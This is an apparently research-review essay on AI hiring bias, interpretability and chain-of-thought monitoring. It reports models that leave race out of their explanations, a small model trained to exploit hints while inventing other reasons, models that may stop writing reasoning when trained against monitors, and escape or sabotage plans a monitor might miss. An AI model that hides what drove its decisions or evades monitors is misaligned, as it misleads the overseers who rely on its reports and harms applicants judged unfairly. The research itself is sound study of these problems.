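Leaving a factor out of an explanation isn't deception if the model has no information about why it preferred an applicant. Editing a direction for race changed the hiring models' decisions, so the models represented race in some form. But a model can represent that Tamika Williams is probably Black without representing that it scored her higher because she is Black. To report that her race raised her score, the model would need some information about its own decision, such as how it would have judged the same résumé under another name. Experiments that edit a direction for race don't show whether a model has this information.

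A model might fail to mention the effect of a name because the effect is hard to detect, rather than because something strongly suppresses any mention of race. A planted hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can repeat, but the effect of a name isn't written anywhere and may be a slight change in the probability of a "yes". This weakens one argument for preferring bias to planted hints, which relies on that suppression.

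Whether a model can't report a bias or deliberately hides it doesn't always matter for monitoring. In both cases, an applicant loses the interview and the monitor misses the reason. Bias is a fair test of whether reading a model's reasoning reveals every important influence on a decision, and so far it doesn't. But the difference matters for predicting what else the monitor will miss. A model that can't report an influence might still write out a plan that it understands, while a model that deliberately hides what it understands might hide the plan too.

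### What a model has to write down

Unlike a hiring decision, a long plan may require written reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, tested how much this matters. METR gave models math problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation or the solution to a second puzzle.

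In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in most hint studies, because a model could pass by writing out the calculation even if it lied about where the numbers came from. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which might have made them more open about using them.

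A second model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where the answer came from a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, even though models often failed to acknowledge those. This result probably wouldn't carry over to hiring. A correct answer to a hard problem looks suspicious if the work is missing, but an unbiased screening model would also write a short, neutral justification.

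Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints raised the rate at which models silently gave the hinted answer by 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Hints that required a calculation raised it by at most 5 points. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge they can't tell whether the models were unable to follow the complex hints silently or just less inclined to.

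The line between these two kinds of hint also differs from model to model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, but most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, a monitor may lose access to steps that it can read today. Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to, but they warn that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against monitors. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's tests showed a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI says the evidence that such models can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told them to.

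These experiments suggest that if a monitor fails to catch bias, that is weak evidence that it would miss an escape plan, but better evidence that it would miss sabotage through many small choices, such as poor settings for an experiment. A model might need to write out a plan to coordinate those choices or avoid an obvious pattern, but a consistent preference could do damage without a written plan.

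*Value Leakage* (2026) studies something between social bias and sabotage. It adds a note about a donation to estimation questions and tests whether models' own values shift their answers. A monitor then judged whether the note had influenced an estimate. For every model, the monitor did much worse when it read only the final response than when it read the reasoning. Reasoning can therefore contain useful evidence of a hidden preference, but the monitor detected the influence no more reliably than a judge that checked whether the model had disclosed its bias. This experiment resembles sabotage more closely than hiring does, because the influence comes from an outcome the model favors.

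### An experiment to separate omission from concealment

Researchers could test whether a model conceals its bias by varying its reason to hide a factor while keeping the factor's effect on the decision the same. They would start with résumés for which changing the name shifts the chance of acceptance by, say, 20 percentage points across repeated runs. They would then look for a harmless factor with a similar effect, perhaps the formality of the writing, which Arcuschin and colleagues found to influence loan decisions.

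If the model rarely mentions either formality or race in its explanations, it may be bad at reporting small influences. But if it mentions formality in 40% of them and never mentions race, something specific to race is keeping race out of the explanations. That still wouldn't prove concealment, because training could have taught the model never to cite race, whether or not it can detect race's effect on its decision.

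The researchers could next change the consequences of mentioning race. In one group of prompts, they would tell the model that a reviewer will throw out any decision whose explanation cites race. In another, they would say that the decisions are part of a study of hidden influences and that nobody will penalize a candid answer. A model that omits race out of fixed habit should do so equally often in both groups, while one that conceals it strategically should mention it more often in the second. Mehta tried a weaker version of this test with hints. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate of mentions only from 20.7% to 21.8%, which could easily be chance. But Mehta's notice also included a request for accurate reasoning, and it gave the models no reason to hide anything.

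A separate test would measure whether the model has any information about its own bias. For each résumé, the model would predict how its chance of saying "yes" would change if the name were changed, and the researchers would compare the prediction with actual runs. A second model would also predict the first model's behavior from the same text. If the first model's predictions are no more accurate than the second's, it may be relying on general knowledge about bias rather than information about itself.

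These tests need a case where the model is known to be concealing something. Arcuschin and colleagues created one when they checked their search. They instructed a model to apply a bias and either state it or keep it secret, and the search caught 85% of the secret biases without mistaking any of the open ones for secret. The prompt of a model told to keep its bias secret contains both the criterion and the order to hide it. If the proposed tests can't distinguish this model from one that merely leaves something out, they won't settle the question for hiring.

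Training a model not to mention what influenced its answers would provide a less certain comparison. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to make a small model exploit hints while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model got 98% of answers right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. It may have learned to hide its use of the hints, or only to write the kind of explanation that training rewarded.

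Researchers could also train models to acknowledge when a hint has influenced them, as *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes. If a model trained this way, with no examples about race, began to cite race only on the résumés where the name mattered, that would be good evidence that it had the information all along. If it cited race on every résumé, it would only have learned to report an influence whether or not there was one. Mehta saw signs of this problem when models were simply instructed to report hints. They appeared to report one in 68% of questions that contained none, although the keyword count may have included responses that denied seeing a hint.

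Any of these changes to the prompt or the training could also change the bias itself, as different instructions did in the hiring experiments. The researchers would have to remeasure the name's effect in every condition and compare explanations only for résumés where that effect had stayed about the same. Otherwise, a model that stopped mentioning race because it had stopped using race would look like one that had started hiding its use of race.

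## Removing gender from a profession classifier

The main test of Marks's plan for judging classifiers by their activations used biographies of nurses and professors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed almost all of a classifier's reliance on gender without using any examples that separated gender from profession. A critic later matched this result by deleting words such as "she", which weakened it as evidence that sparse autoencoders have practical uses.

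### The problem and the data

In Marks's problem of behaviorally identical classifiers, the overseer may examine activations but may not use labeled examples on which the classifiers disagree, because a few of those would be enough to identify the right classifier. In his hard version, the overseer sees no task inputs outside the ambiguous set. In a relaxed version, the overseer also sees inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not their correct labels.

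Marks and his coauthors built a case of the hard version from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. They scored the results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and averaged the activations from its second-to-last layer over all the words. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages to answer "professor" or "nurse", leaving the language model unchanged. This gave the overseer one suspect classifier and no good one to compare it with, which Marks thinks makes the problem harder, if anything.

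On the balanced set, a classifier that had learned only about professions would score 50% on gender, since half the nurses are men. This one scored 87% on gender (counting "nurse" as a guess that the person is a woman) and only 62% on profession. The two scores together reveal where it went wrong. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Each time it gets the profession of somebody in the second group wrong, it gets their gender right, so

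profession accuracy = (a + b)/2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

From the exact scores of 61.9% and 87.4%, the classifier's accuracy works out to 99.3% on the kinds of people in its training data and 24.5% on everyone else.

### How SHIFT works

The researchers called their procedure SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps, and the overseer doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem.

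The first step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. The researchers used sparse autoencoders at 16 places in the network. One of them worked on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words before the first layer processes them. For a biography x with the correct label y, they measured the classifier's error as m(x) = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature is then

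m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x).

Suppose the classifier is 95% sure that a female nurse is a nurse, but only 70% sure when a feature for female pronouns is turned off. The error rises from 0.05 to 0.36, so the feature has an effect of about 0.31. Repeating this for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when each feature changes slightly. They kept the 67 features with the largest average effects.

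In the second step, a person looks at each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. For each feature, the researchers read passages that activated it, taken from a large collection of general text, and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

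One commenter suspected that this step breaks the rules, because a large collection of general text presumably mentions some male nurses. Marks replied that a feature for female pronouns would be about as easy to recognize from the ambiguous biographies alone. An overseer limited to those biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when the woman is a nurse, but Marks considered that hypothesis a bit crazy. He conceded that such doubts might be more serious with larger models and subtler behavior.

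The third step switches off the 55 features. The optional fourth step retrains the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those features off. Gender still predicts the label perfectly in these biographies, but the classifier can no longer easily read it from the activations, so it has to rely on profession.

The table gives the balanced-set accuracies that Marks and colleagues report. The last two columns are a and b, calculated from the first two.

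| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

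With retraining, SHIFT did as well as training on balanced data, which the overseer in this problem doesn't have.

The comparison with neurons, the network's basic units, made the result more impressive. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, so a person couldn't choose which to remove. Instead, they used the labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, but removing these still worked much worse than removing features. They also tested a classifier given only each biography's similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and it reached 83% accuracy on profession. When they repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, this keyword method reached 90%, against 95% for SHIFT with retraining, which in hindsight suggested that the task was easy.

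### Deleting "she"

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that sparse autoencoders would have passed this test even if they had found only features for particular words. Ten of the 55 features came from the autoencoder on the embeddings, where the network has not yet combined a word with its context. Switching off all 55 features gave 88.5% accuracy on profession overall and 76% on the worst of the four groups. Switching off only the ten embedding features gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

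The ten word features therefore did better than the other 45, but the 45 alone still raised accuracy from 62% to 84%. The two sets seem largely to duplicate each other. Marks and colleagues had observed that many of the influential features simply detect gendered pronouns or names, and even a feature deep in the network can detect a single word. The result for the 45 may therefore not show that SHIFT would also work where no single word reveals the answer.

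The critic then trained an ordinary linear classifier, without autoencoders, on the ambiguous biographies after deleting pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles. It reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

These figures slightly overstate how well word deletion works, because the critic took activations from an earlier layer than the original experiment did. At the original layer, word deletion gave only 86.5%. Choosing between the layers by their accuracy on the balanced set would require labels that are not supposed to be available in this problem.

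But another of the critic's results makes the choice of layer less important. The critic trained a classifier on the average of the embeddings in each biography, taken from a different language model, without using any of that model's layers. After word deletion, the classifier got 92.7% on profession. One trained on balanced data got 89%, but which one scored higher may be due to chance, since the critic reports only a single run. Averaging embeddings doesn't preserve word order, so the vocabulary of a biography is enough to tell these nurses from these professors.

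The critic prints two biographies whose job titles a classifier can still use after "she" and "he" are deleted. One woman has been a "Nursing Assistant, Staff Nurse, Assistant Nurse Manager", and a man with a Ph.D. in electrical engineering has been a visiting assistant professor and then an assistant professor. The critic's deletions would also have left in the nurse's first name, Alison, and the phrase "mother of two". Word deletion worked without removing every trace of gender, probably because the remaining traces were much weaker clues than the words about the job.

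### What the reply left open

Marks conceded the comparison with word deletion, and he was unsure whether SHIFT had done anything more than delete gendered words in a roundabout way. He found only very weak evidence that it had, from the results without the embedding features. He thought only experiments on other tasks could settle the question.

He did claim that SHIFT has one smaller advantage, that it can expose a spurious cue nobody has noticed. A researcher who deletes gendered words must already suspect that the classifier relies on gender.

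The biographies are a poor test of this advantage too. A researcher who suspected nothing could list the words that best distinguish the two groups of biographies in the training data, and "she" and "he" would almost certainly be near the top. To show that SHIFT is better at discovering cues, researchers would have to give some people the list of words and others the features, then compare how often each group found the problem. With these biographies, both groups would probably find it in minutes.

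### Other professions and product reviews

Before the critique appeared, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the features instead of a person. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, and it tended to miss features related to a concept. In a faster version, the researchers skipped the judge and removed the features that contributed most to a classifier for the spurious cue. That version requires someone to name the cue first, so it loses the advantage Marks claimed.

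The benchmark scores an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, switching off the 55 features in the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

An appendix already contained the result that the critic later repeated. Removing gender features from the embeddings alone raised accuracy on profession from 59% to 86%, close to the 88% reached using all 16 autoencoders. Using a single autoencoder of a newer design, placed late in the network, raised it to 90%. So a good autoencoder can remove the gender signal after the network has processed the words, although this doesn't show that the signal was anything more than the words.

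Karvonen and colleagues also found that the bias depended on the language model and the training settings. With Pythia-70M, classifiers trained on the ambiguous biographies relied mostly on gender, as before. With Gemma-2-2B, they relied mostly on profession, scoring 86% on profession and 64% on gender for professors and nurses. The researchers therefore reversed the task for Gemma, removing features for profession and measuring how much better the classifier became at identifying gender. When the classifier processed many biographies at a time during training, its accuracy on gender fell below 55%, close to chance. Yet in the original researchers' experiment with Gemma, the classifier had relied mainly on gender.

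The direction hardly matters for comparing autoencoders, because a good one should be able to separate the two concepts either way. But a testbed of bias mitigation depends heavily on it, and researchers have to check for the bias again each time they change the model or the training.

The benchmark also included Amazon reviews, where the two concepts were the type of product and whether the review was positive. Marks suggested this task for testing SHIFT against word deletion. Deleting a short list of words, as one can with pronouns, would not hide a reviewer's opinion, because one customer may write "terrible" while another writes that the charger lasted a week. With Gemma, the reviews still distinguished better autoencoders from worse ones, but Karvonen and colleagues did not compare the autoencoders with word deletion. They left Pythia-70M out of this part because classifiers built on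 it were bad at recognizing the type of product.

### Stereotypes with no words to delete

A later experiment on social bias avoids the problem of gendered words in a different way. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight occupations and told it to write a gender, a race or a level of education next to each. The word "engineer" contains no pronoun to delete, so any link with men has to come from the model.

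The researchers wanted to remove such stereotypes without stopping the model from recognizing the gender or race that a name suggests. They switched off up to 100 features in each layer, choosing either those with the largest effect on the model's answer or those whose activity most closely tracked a demographic group. For gender and race, removing the features with the largest effects worked better. It reduced stereotypes about occupations, and the model could still classify names. For education, doing so made the bias worse overall, and removing the features that tracked a group worked better.

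To measure gender and race bias, Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers with an even split between groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c))

Here P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is its share in an even split. The measure is zero when the shares match. In one test, switching off features that affected how the model assigned genders to names reduced the measure by 6% and slightly raised accuracy on names. A 6% fall can be a very small change, such as a model going from labeling 70% of workers male to labeling about 69.4% male. A model that assigned genders at random would also score almost perfectly, so a good score doesn't show that the remaining answers are sensible.

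This task is harder than the biography task because there is no obvious spurious word to remove. But it doesn't answer Marks's question about SHIFT, because no person inspected the features to decide which were irrelevant, and no classifier had to learn a profession from ambiguous data. The natural baseline would also change from deleting words to telling the model to ignore stereotypes.

### The topic or the dataset

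The critic blamed the dataset and explicitly did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and the results support this view. In the biographies, a handful of words reveal gender and a different handful reveal profession, so a method needs little insight into the network to separate them. Any two concepts that are this easy to separate would have the same problem, whether or not they relate to bias.

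English marks gender with a few very common words, so gender is unusually easy to delete from a text, which weakens the test. Other kinds of social bias don't have this problem. In the experiments on African American English, models rated speakers harshly because of their dialect, which involves grammar as well as vocabulary. Researchers could train a classifier on posts by people in two professions, where everyone in one profession writes in that dialect and no one in the other does. Deleting every sign of the dialect would mean rewriting the posts. If SHIFT brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data, and deleting the most distinctive words did not, SHIFT would clearly be doing more than deleting words.

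Harder data on bias would not address the critic's other complaint, that researchers should think more about which concepts they separate. Gender and profession are very different from the pair that matters most for safety, which is doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person. The critic noted that later work on methods like SHIFT had used more complex datasets with promising results, but still in fairly artificial settings. One proposal was to use SHIFT on reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, so that they reward flattery less. A dialect experiment could show whether SHIFT works beyond single words, which would be worth knowing before anyone relied on it for reward models. But an overseer can recognize a feature for dialect far more easily than one for telling people what they want to hear.

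Researchers can also easily check whether a dataset is too simple before they test a sophisticated method on it. They can delete the words most closely tied to the spurious cue and train a classifier on the remaining words, ignoring their order. If it does about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, as the critic's did, good results on the dataset can't show that a method captures anything beyond individual words.

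## Steering hiring decisions away from race and gender

Instructions to ignore race and gender worked in simple hiring prompts but failed in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks therefore tried editing the model's activations while it processed each application. They used affine concept editing, which moves the activations for every applicant to the same neutral point between two groups.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

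The edit needs a direction for each attribute. To find one for race, Karvonen and Marks ran each model on the artificial decision cases from Tamkin and colleagues. At each layer, they averaged the activations for cases about white people (r₁) and for cases about Black people (r₂). They then divided the difference by σ, which lists how much each number in the activations typically varies:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + 0.0001)

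Without this scaling, a few numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons could dominate the direction. The small constant prevents division by zero. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1.

To find the position of an activation v along this direction, we multiply each number in v by the matching number in u and add the results. We can write this as v·u. The neutral point is halfway between the average positions of the two groups:

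b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

The edit shifts v along u until its position is b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks computed a second direction for gender and subtracted both corrections at every layer and for every piece of the text.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that r₁ = (7, 5), r₂ = (1, 1) and σ = (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing each entry by the matching entry of σ gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The average position along u is 8.2 for white people and 1.4 for Black people, and the midpoint is 4.8.

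Suppose a résumé with a white-sounding name produces the activation (6, 3). Its position is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, which is 1.2 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (5.28, 2.04), whose position is 4.8. If the same résumé has a position of 2.6 under a Black-sounding name, the edit raises that to 4.8 too.

Some information about race remains after the edit. In the example, the edit moves the group averages to (4.96, 2.28) and (3.04, 3.72), reducing the distance between them from 7.2 to 2.4. A gap remains because the scaling tilted u away from the line between the averages, and later layers could use it. The edit aims only to stop race from influencing decisions, so its success depends on the model's decisions afterward.

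Karvonen and Marks also tried a simpler edit that sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the two groups, so the network would be working with activations unlike those it normally produces. This edit worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### Smaller gaps and different interview rates

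With the midpoint edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. This held when the prompt described General Motors and asked for the top 10% of candidates, and also when a candidate's college was the only signal of race. The prompts still contained instructions against bias, so these results reflect the edit and the instructions together.

To check for damage, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects. They also recorded how many applicants each model accepted. The interview rates in the table come from the realistic setting, where the models had been biased.

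| Model | Change in MMLU score | Interview rate before the edit | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That is plausible for Mistral, whose race gap had been about 11 points. Lowering the rate for Black applicants to the rate for white applicants would reduce the average by about 5.5 points, close to the actual fall of 6.8.

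Raising the acceptance rate for white applicants to match the rate for Black applicants can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's average rate rose by 13.5 points. None of the four models had a race gap of more than about 11 points in this setting, so closing the gap this way would add at most about 5.5 points to the average. The model must also have become more lenient towards Black applicants, accepting at least 65% of them, up from at most about 59%.

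A test that swaps names can't detect this side effect, because a more lenient model may still treat both versions of a résumé alike. Without separate evidence about who was qualified, we can't tell whether the extra 135 interviews per 1,000 applicants were an improvement or a mistake. In the simple setting, where the models had shown little bias, the edit changed interview rates by at most 1.8 percentage points.

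### A comparison with further training

Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with further training, the obvious alternative for a company that controls its own model. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, but with benchmark questions instead of résumés. Its main benchmark was BBQ, a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In half of them, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the right choice is something like "can't answer". For example, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding, and the model has to say who was driving. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose David Li.

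Siddique and colleagues computed a direction for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age and race, using 300 pairs of prompts per direction. The prompts in each pair contained the same question, one with a more stereotypical answer and the other with a less stereotypical one. When they added a multiple of the direction to Mistral's activations in a middle layer, the model answered that it couldn't tell who was driving. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same data.

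Steering did better than training on 12 of 17 measures of bias. It also lowered the model's MMLU score far less, from 50.7% to 46.8%. Training lowered it to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Siddique and colleagues blame overfitting, which means that the model learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

A competent developer would have noticed the damage and trained the model more gently. Siddique and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength by testing several options, but they describe only one training configuration. The comparison isn't yet the "fair fight" that Marks wants for interpretability methods. It shows that careless training can do more harm than steering, but not whether steering beats training done well.

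### When the prompt changes

The directions in the hiring study came from artificial cases but still worked on real résumés, although an earlier study gave reason to expect they wouldn't. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on invented applications for universities and jobs. One of them, Gemma 2B, admitted 62% of applicants with white-sounding names and 50% of those with Black-sounding names.

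Nguyen and Tan looked for a whole set of directions that carry information about race, known as a subspace. Let s and t be the activations for two applicants, and let Ps and Pt be the parts of s and t that lie in the subspace. The researchers replaced t with

t′ = t − Pt + Ps

If the subspace encodes only race, the model should decide after the swap as though the second applicant had the first applicant's name. An automated search adjusted the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. In new admissions cases, the swap produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

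To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's Pt with the average over all applicants. Their measure of bias compares decisions about the same profile under names from four racial groups, and is zero if the decisions always agree. The edit reduced measured bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

A score of zero can also mean that the model rejects everyone. When Nguyen and Tan deleted the hiring subspace instead of averaging it, Gemma rejected every applicant and so scored zero. Some written instructions had the same result. Another instruction, which told Gemma not to discriminate, more than doubled its bias.

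The subspace from admissions also worked on hiring, where it reduced bias by 63% and raised the acceptance rate by about 4 points. But it failed when the same kind of admissions profile was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit greatly reduced bias, but so did averaging all the activations in that layer, which suggests that the particular subspace contributed little. The edit was less effective on the other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B. It reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring, and the subspace did not transfer to other settings.

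Karvonen and Marks knew about this failure and took their directions from artificial cases partly to see whether they would transfer. Several differences might explain why they did:

- Karvonen and Marks edited one direction each for race and gender. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations, and so much space probably contained more than race.
- Tamkin and colleagues' cases describe many kinds of decision, whereas each of Nguyen and Tan's subspaces came from a single template.
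- The successful edit applied to the whole text and every layer. The other applied to one layer at the last piece of the prompt, just before the model answered.
- The models in the hiring study were several times larger.

Neither study varied these one at a time, so we don't know which mattered. Until somebody does, a developer who finds a direction with one kind of prompt can't assume it will work with another.

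Activations might also help show when a simple test is misleading. Karvonen and Marks took models that appeared fair in the simple setting and measured which sparse autoencoder features most affected the decision. Models with more race and gender features among the most influential seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts. But they warn that this pattern may be due to chance, because they had only a few models and many possible ways to analyze them. When they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, the results were inconsistent.

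### Effects on other topics

A developer who changes one behavior may change others without noticing. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looks for such effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features of a sparse autoencoder that seemed related to social bias or politics, and added each feature's direction to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge changed little for any of the features. Beyond that range, the scores fell sharply.

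In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024), researchers asked Claude to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while varying the strength of a feature they had labeled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

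Even within the safe range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. The gender feature responds to discussions of gender bias, but raising it from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, whereas a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 4.

Some of the wider effects of steering were beneficial. Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine of BBQ's categories. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the same questions, but the other did not.

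These experiments differ from the hiring study because Anthropic's researchers added the same amount to the activations whatever the prompt contained. In the two-dimensional example, this would move both group averages the same distance along u, so they would remain 6.8 apart. Adding a direction can make a model more cautious about everybody, but it doesn't remove the difference between applicants, whereas moving both applicants to the midpoint removes the difference along u.

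Prompts can have unintended effects too. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when Durmus and colleagues told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. Anti-immigration views may be a reasonable guess for someone who opposes abortion, since opinions on the two subjects often go together. Even so, a developer can't avoid side effects by using instructions instead of editing activations.

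Training can also change behavior it doesn't target. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models on BBQ's gender questions, using pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models on the other categories to see whether reducing one bias had increased another, an effect they call bias spillover. On average, accuracy improved in every category for all three models.

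On questions where the text didn't contain the answer, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. The averages across both kinds of question still rose because the models improved so much on questions with a clear answer.

Paraschou and colleagues interpret this decline as greater unfairness, but their measure can't establish that because it counts any choice of a person as wrong when the right answer is "unknown", whether or not the choice follows a stereotype. The models may only have started guessing more often. That would still be a harmful side effect of the training, but it might need a different remedy than increased prejudice would.

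### Removing bias without removing recognition

A model sometimes needs to recognize race or gender, for instance when a user asks it to find discrimination in a company's records. Karvonen and Marks don't try to remove these concepts from the model altogether, but their test of general knowledge wouldn't necessarily show whether the edit had damaged the model's ability to recognize them.

When Shan and Mueller switched off the features that most affected how Gemma-2-9B matched names to racial groups, racial bias in the model's answers about occupations fell by 34%, while its accuracy on names fell by only about 2%.

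However, this result depended heavily on which features they chose. When they switched off only the features that both affected the answer and tracked a racial group, accuracy on names held steady but bias could rise by more than 95%. This is surprising because those features look like the most precise target. Many of the features that worked better responded to formal or technical language rather than race. A person who chose features by their labels, as in SHIFT, would probably have left some of them on.

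The overall reduction also hid differences between occupations. The model's answers about engineers and developers became much more even across races, while its answers about janitors and carpenters became less even. A company that used the edited model to hire carpenters could make its decisions worse.

Less awareness of race may not always mean less bias. Paraschou and colleagues discuss earlier research in which post-trained models often failed to represent race internally when the context was ambiguous. This may have kept the models from applying what they had learned about avoiding racial bias. If so, an edit that hides race from a model could make such cases worse. The hiring results suggest that hiding race can help, perhaps because those models had recognized the applicants' race and were giving it weight. A developer would need to know which of these problems a model has before choosing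 an edit.

### What depends on a known target

Anyone who steers a model, whether to reduce flattery or racial bias, has to check for unintended changes in its behavior and test it under unfamiliar prompts. In Nguyen and Tan's work, a model that rejected everybody got a perfect score, just as a model that refuses every request will never flatter anyone. A measure of the unwanted behavior is therefore useless without a measure of whether the model still does its job.

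Other parts of the hiring result depend on knowing that race and gender should make no difference. Karvonen and Marks used this knowledge to group the artificial cases, to choose where to move the activations, and to check the result by swapping names. Even in hiring, they had to name the attributes first. Their edit covers two races and two genders, and they did not test whether it reduces age or disability bias.

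The midpoint would be harder to justify for other behavior. In hiring, the exact position hardly matters as long as it is the same for everyone and the network can still function. A developer who wants an honest model would have to push the activations towards the honest end instead of halfway, and find out how far they can go before the model stops working properly, as Anthropic's researchers did with their features.

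Sometimes a model should use a piece of information, but correctly. For example, some jobs require a degree, so when Shan and Mueller tested for education bias, they compared the model's answers with American employment statistics instead of an even split. Switching off the features that tracked a level of education reduced measured bias by about 31%, but switching off the features with the largest effect on the answers raised it by 75.5%. In the second case, the model increasingly answered "bachelor's degree" whatever the job, even for counselors, whom it had mostly assigned a master's before.

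The right result for race was indifference, and even a crude edit that removes information about race may move a model closer to it. But the right way to treat education depended on the job, and removing the wrong information made the model worse. Success in hiring is therefore better evidence for edits that make a model ignore something than for edits that make it use information well. For example, a model that helps with a research plan has to consider the user's opinions without agreeing merely to please. Moving every opinion to a midpoint would reduce the flattery by hiding what the user thinks from the model.

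## Do developers agree on the target and try to reach it?

When Karvonen and Marks compare hiring bias to realistic misalignment, they assume that AI companies want their models to ignore race and gender and have worked hard to make them do so. Commenters on the online post about the study disputed both assumptions.

### What the companies wanted

One commenter said that a tilt towards Black and female candidates may suit the companies. Most of the pressure on them comes from academics and reporters who, the commenter thought, largely favor affirmative action. A model that seemed to discriminate against Black applicants would cause a scandal, so a company might prefer to err in the other direction, especially if the model never mentioned the tilt. The commenter thought that companies had little reason to change the tilt, but didn't think they had planned it.

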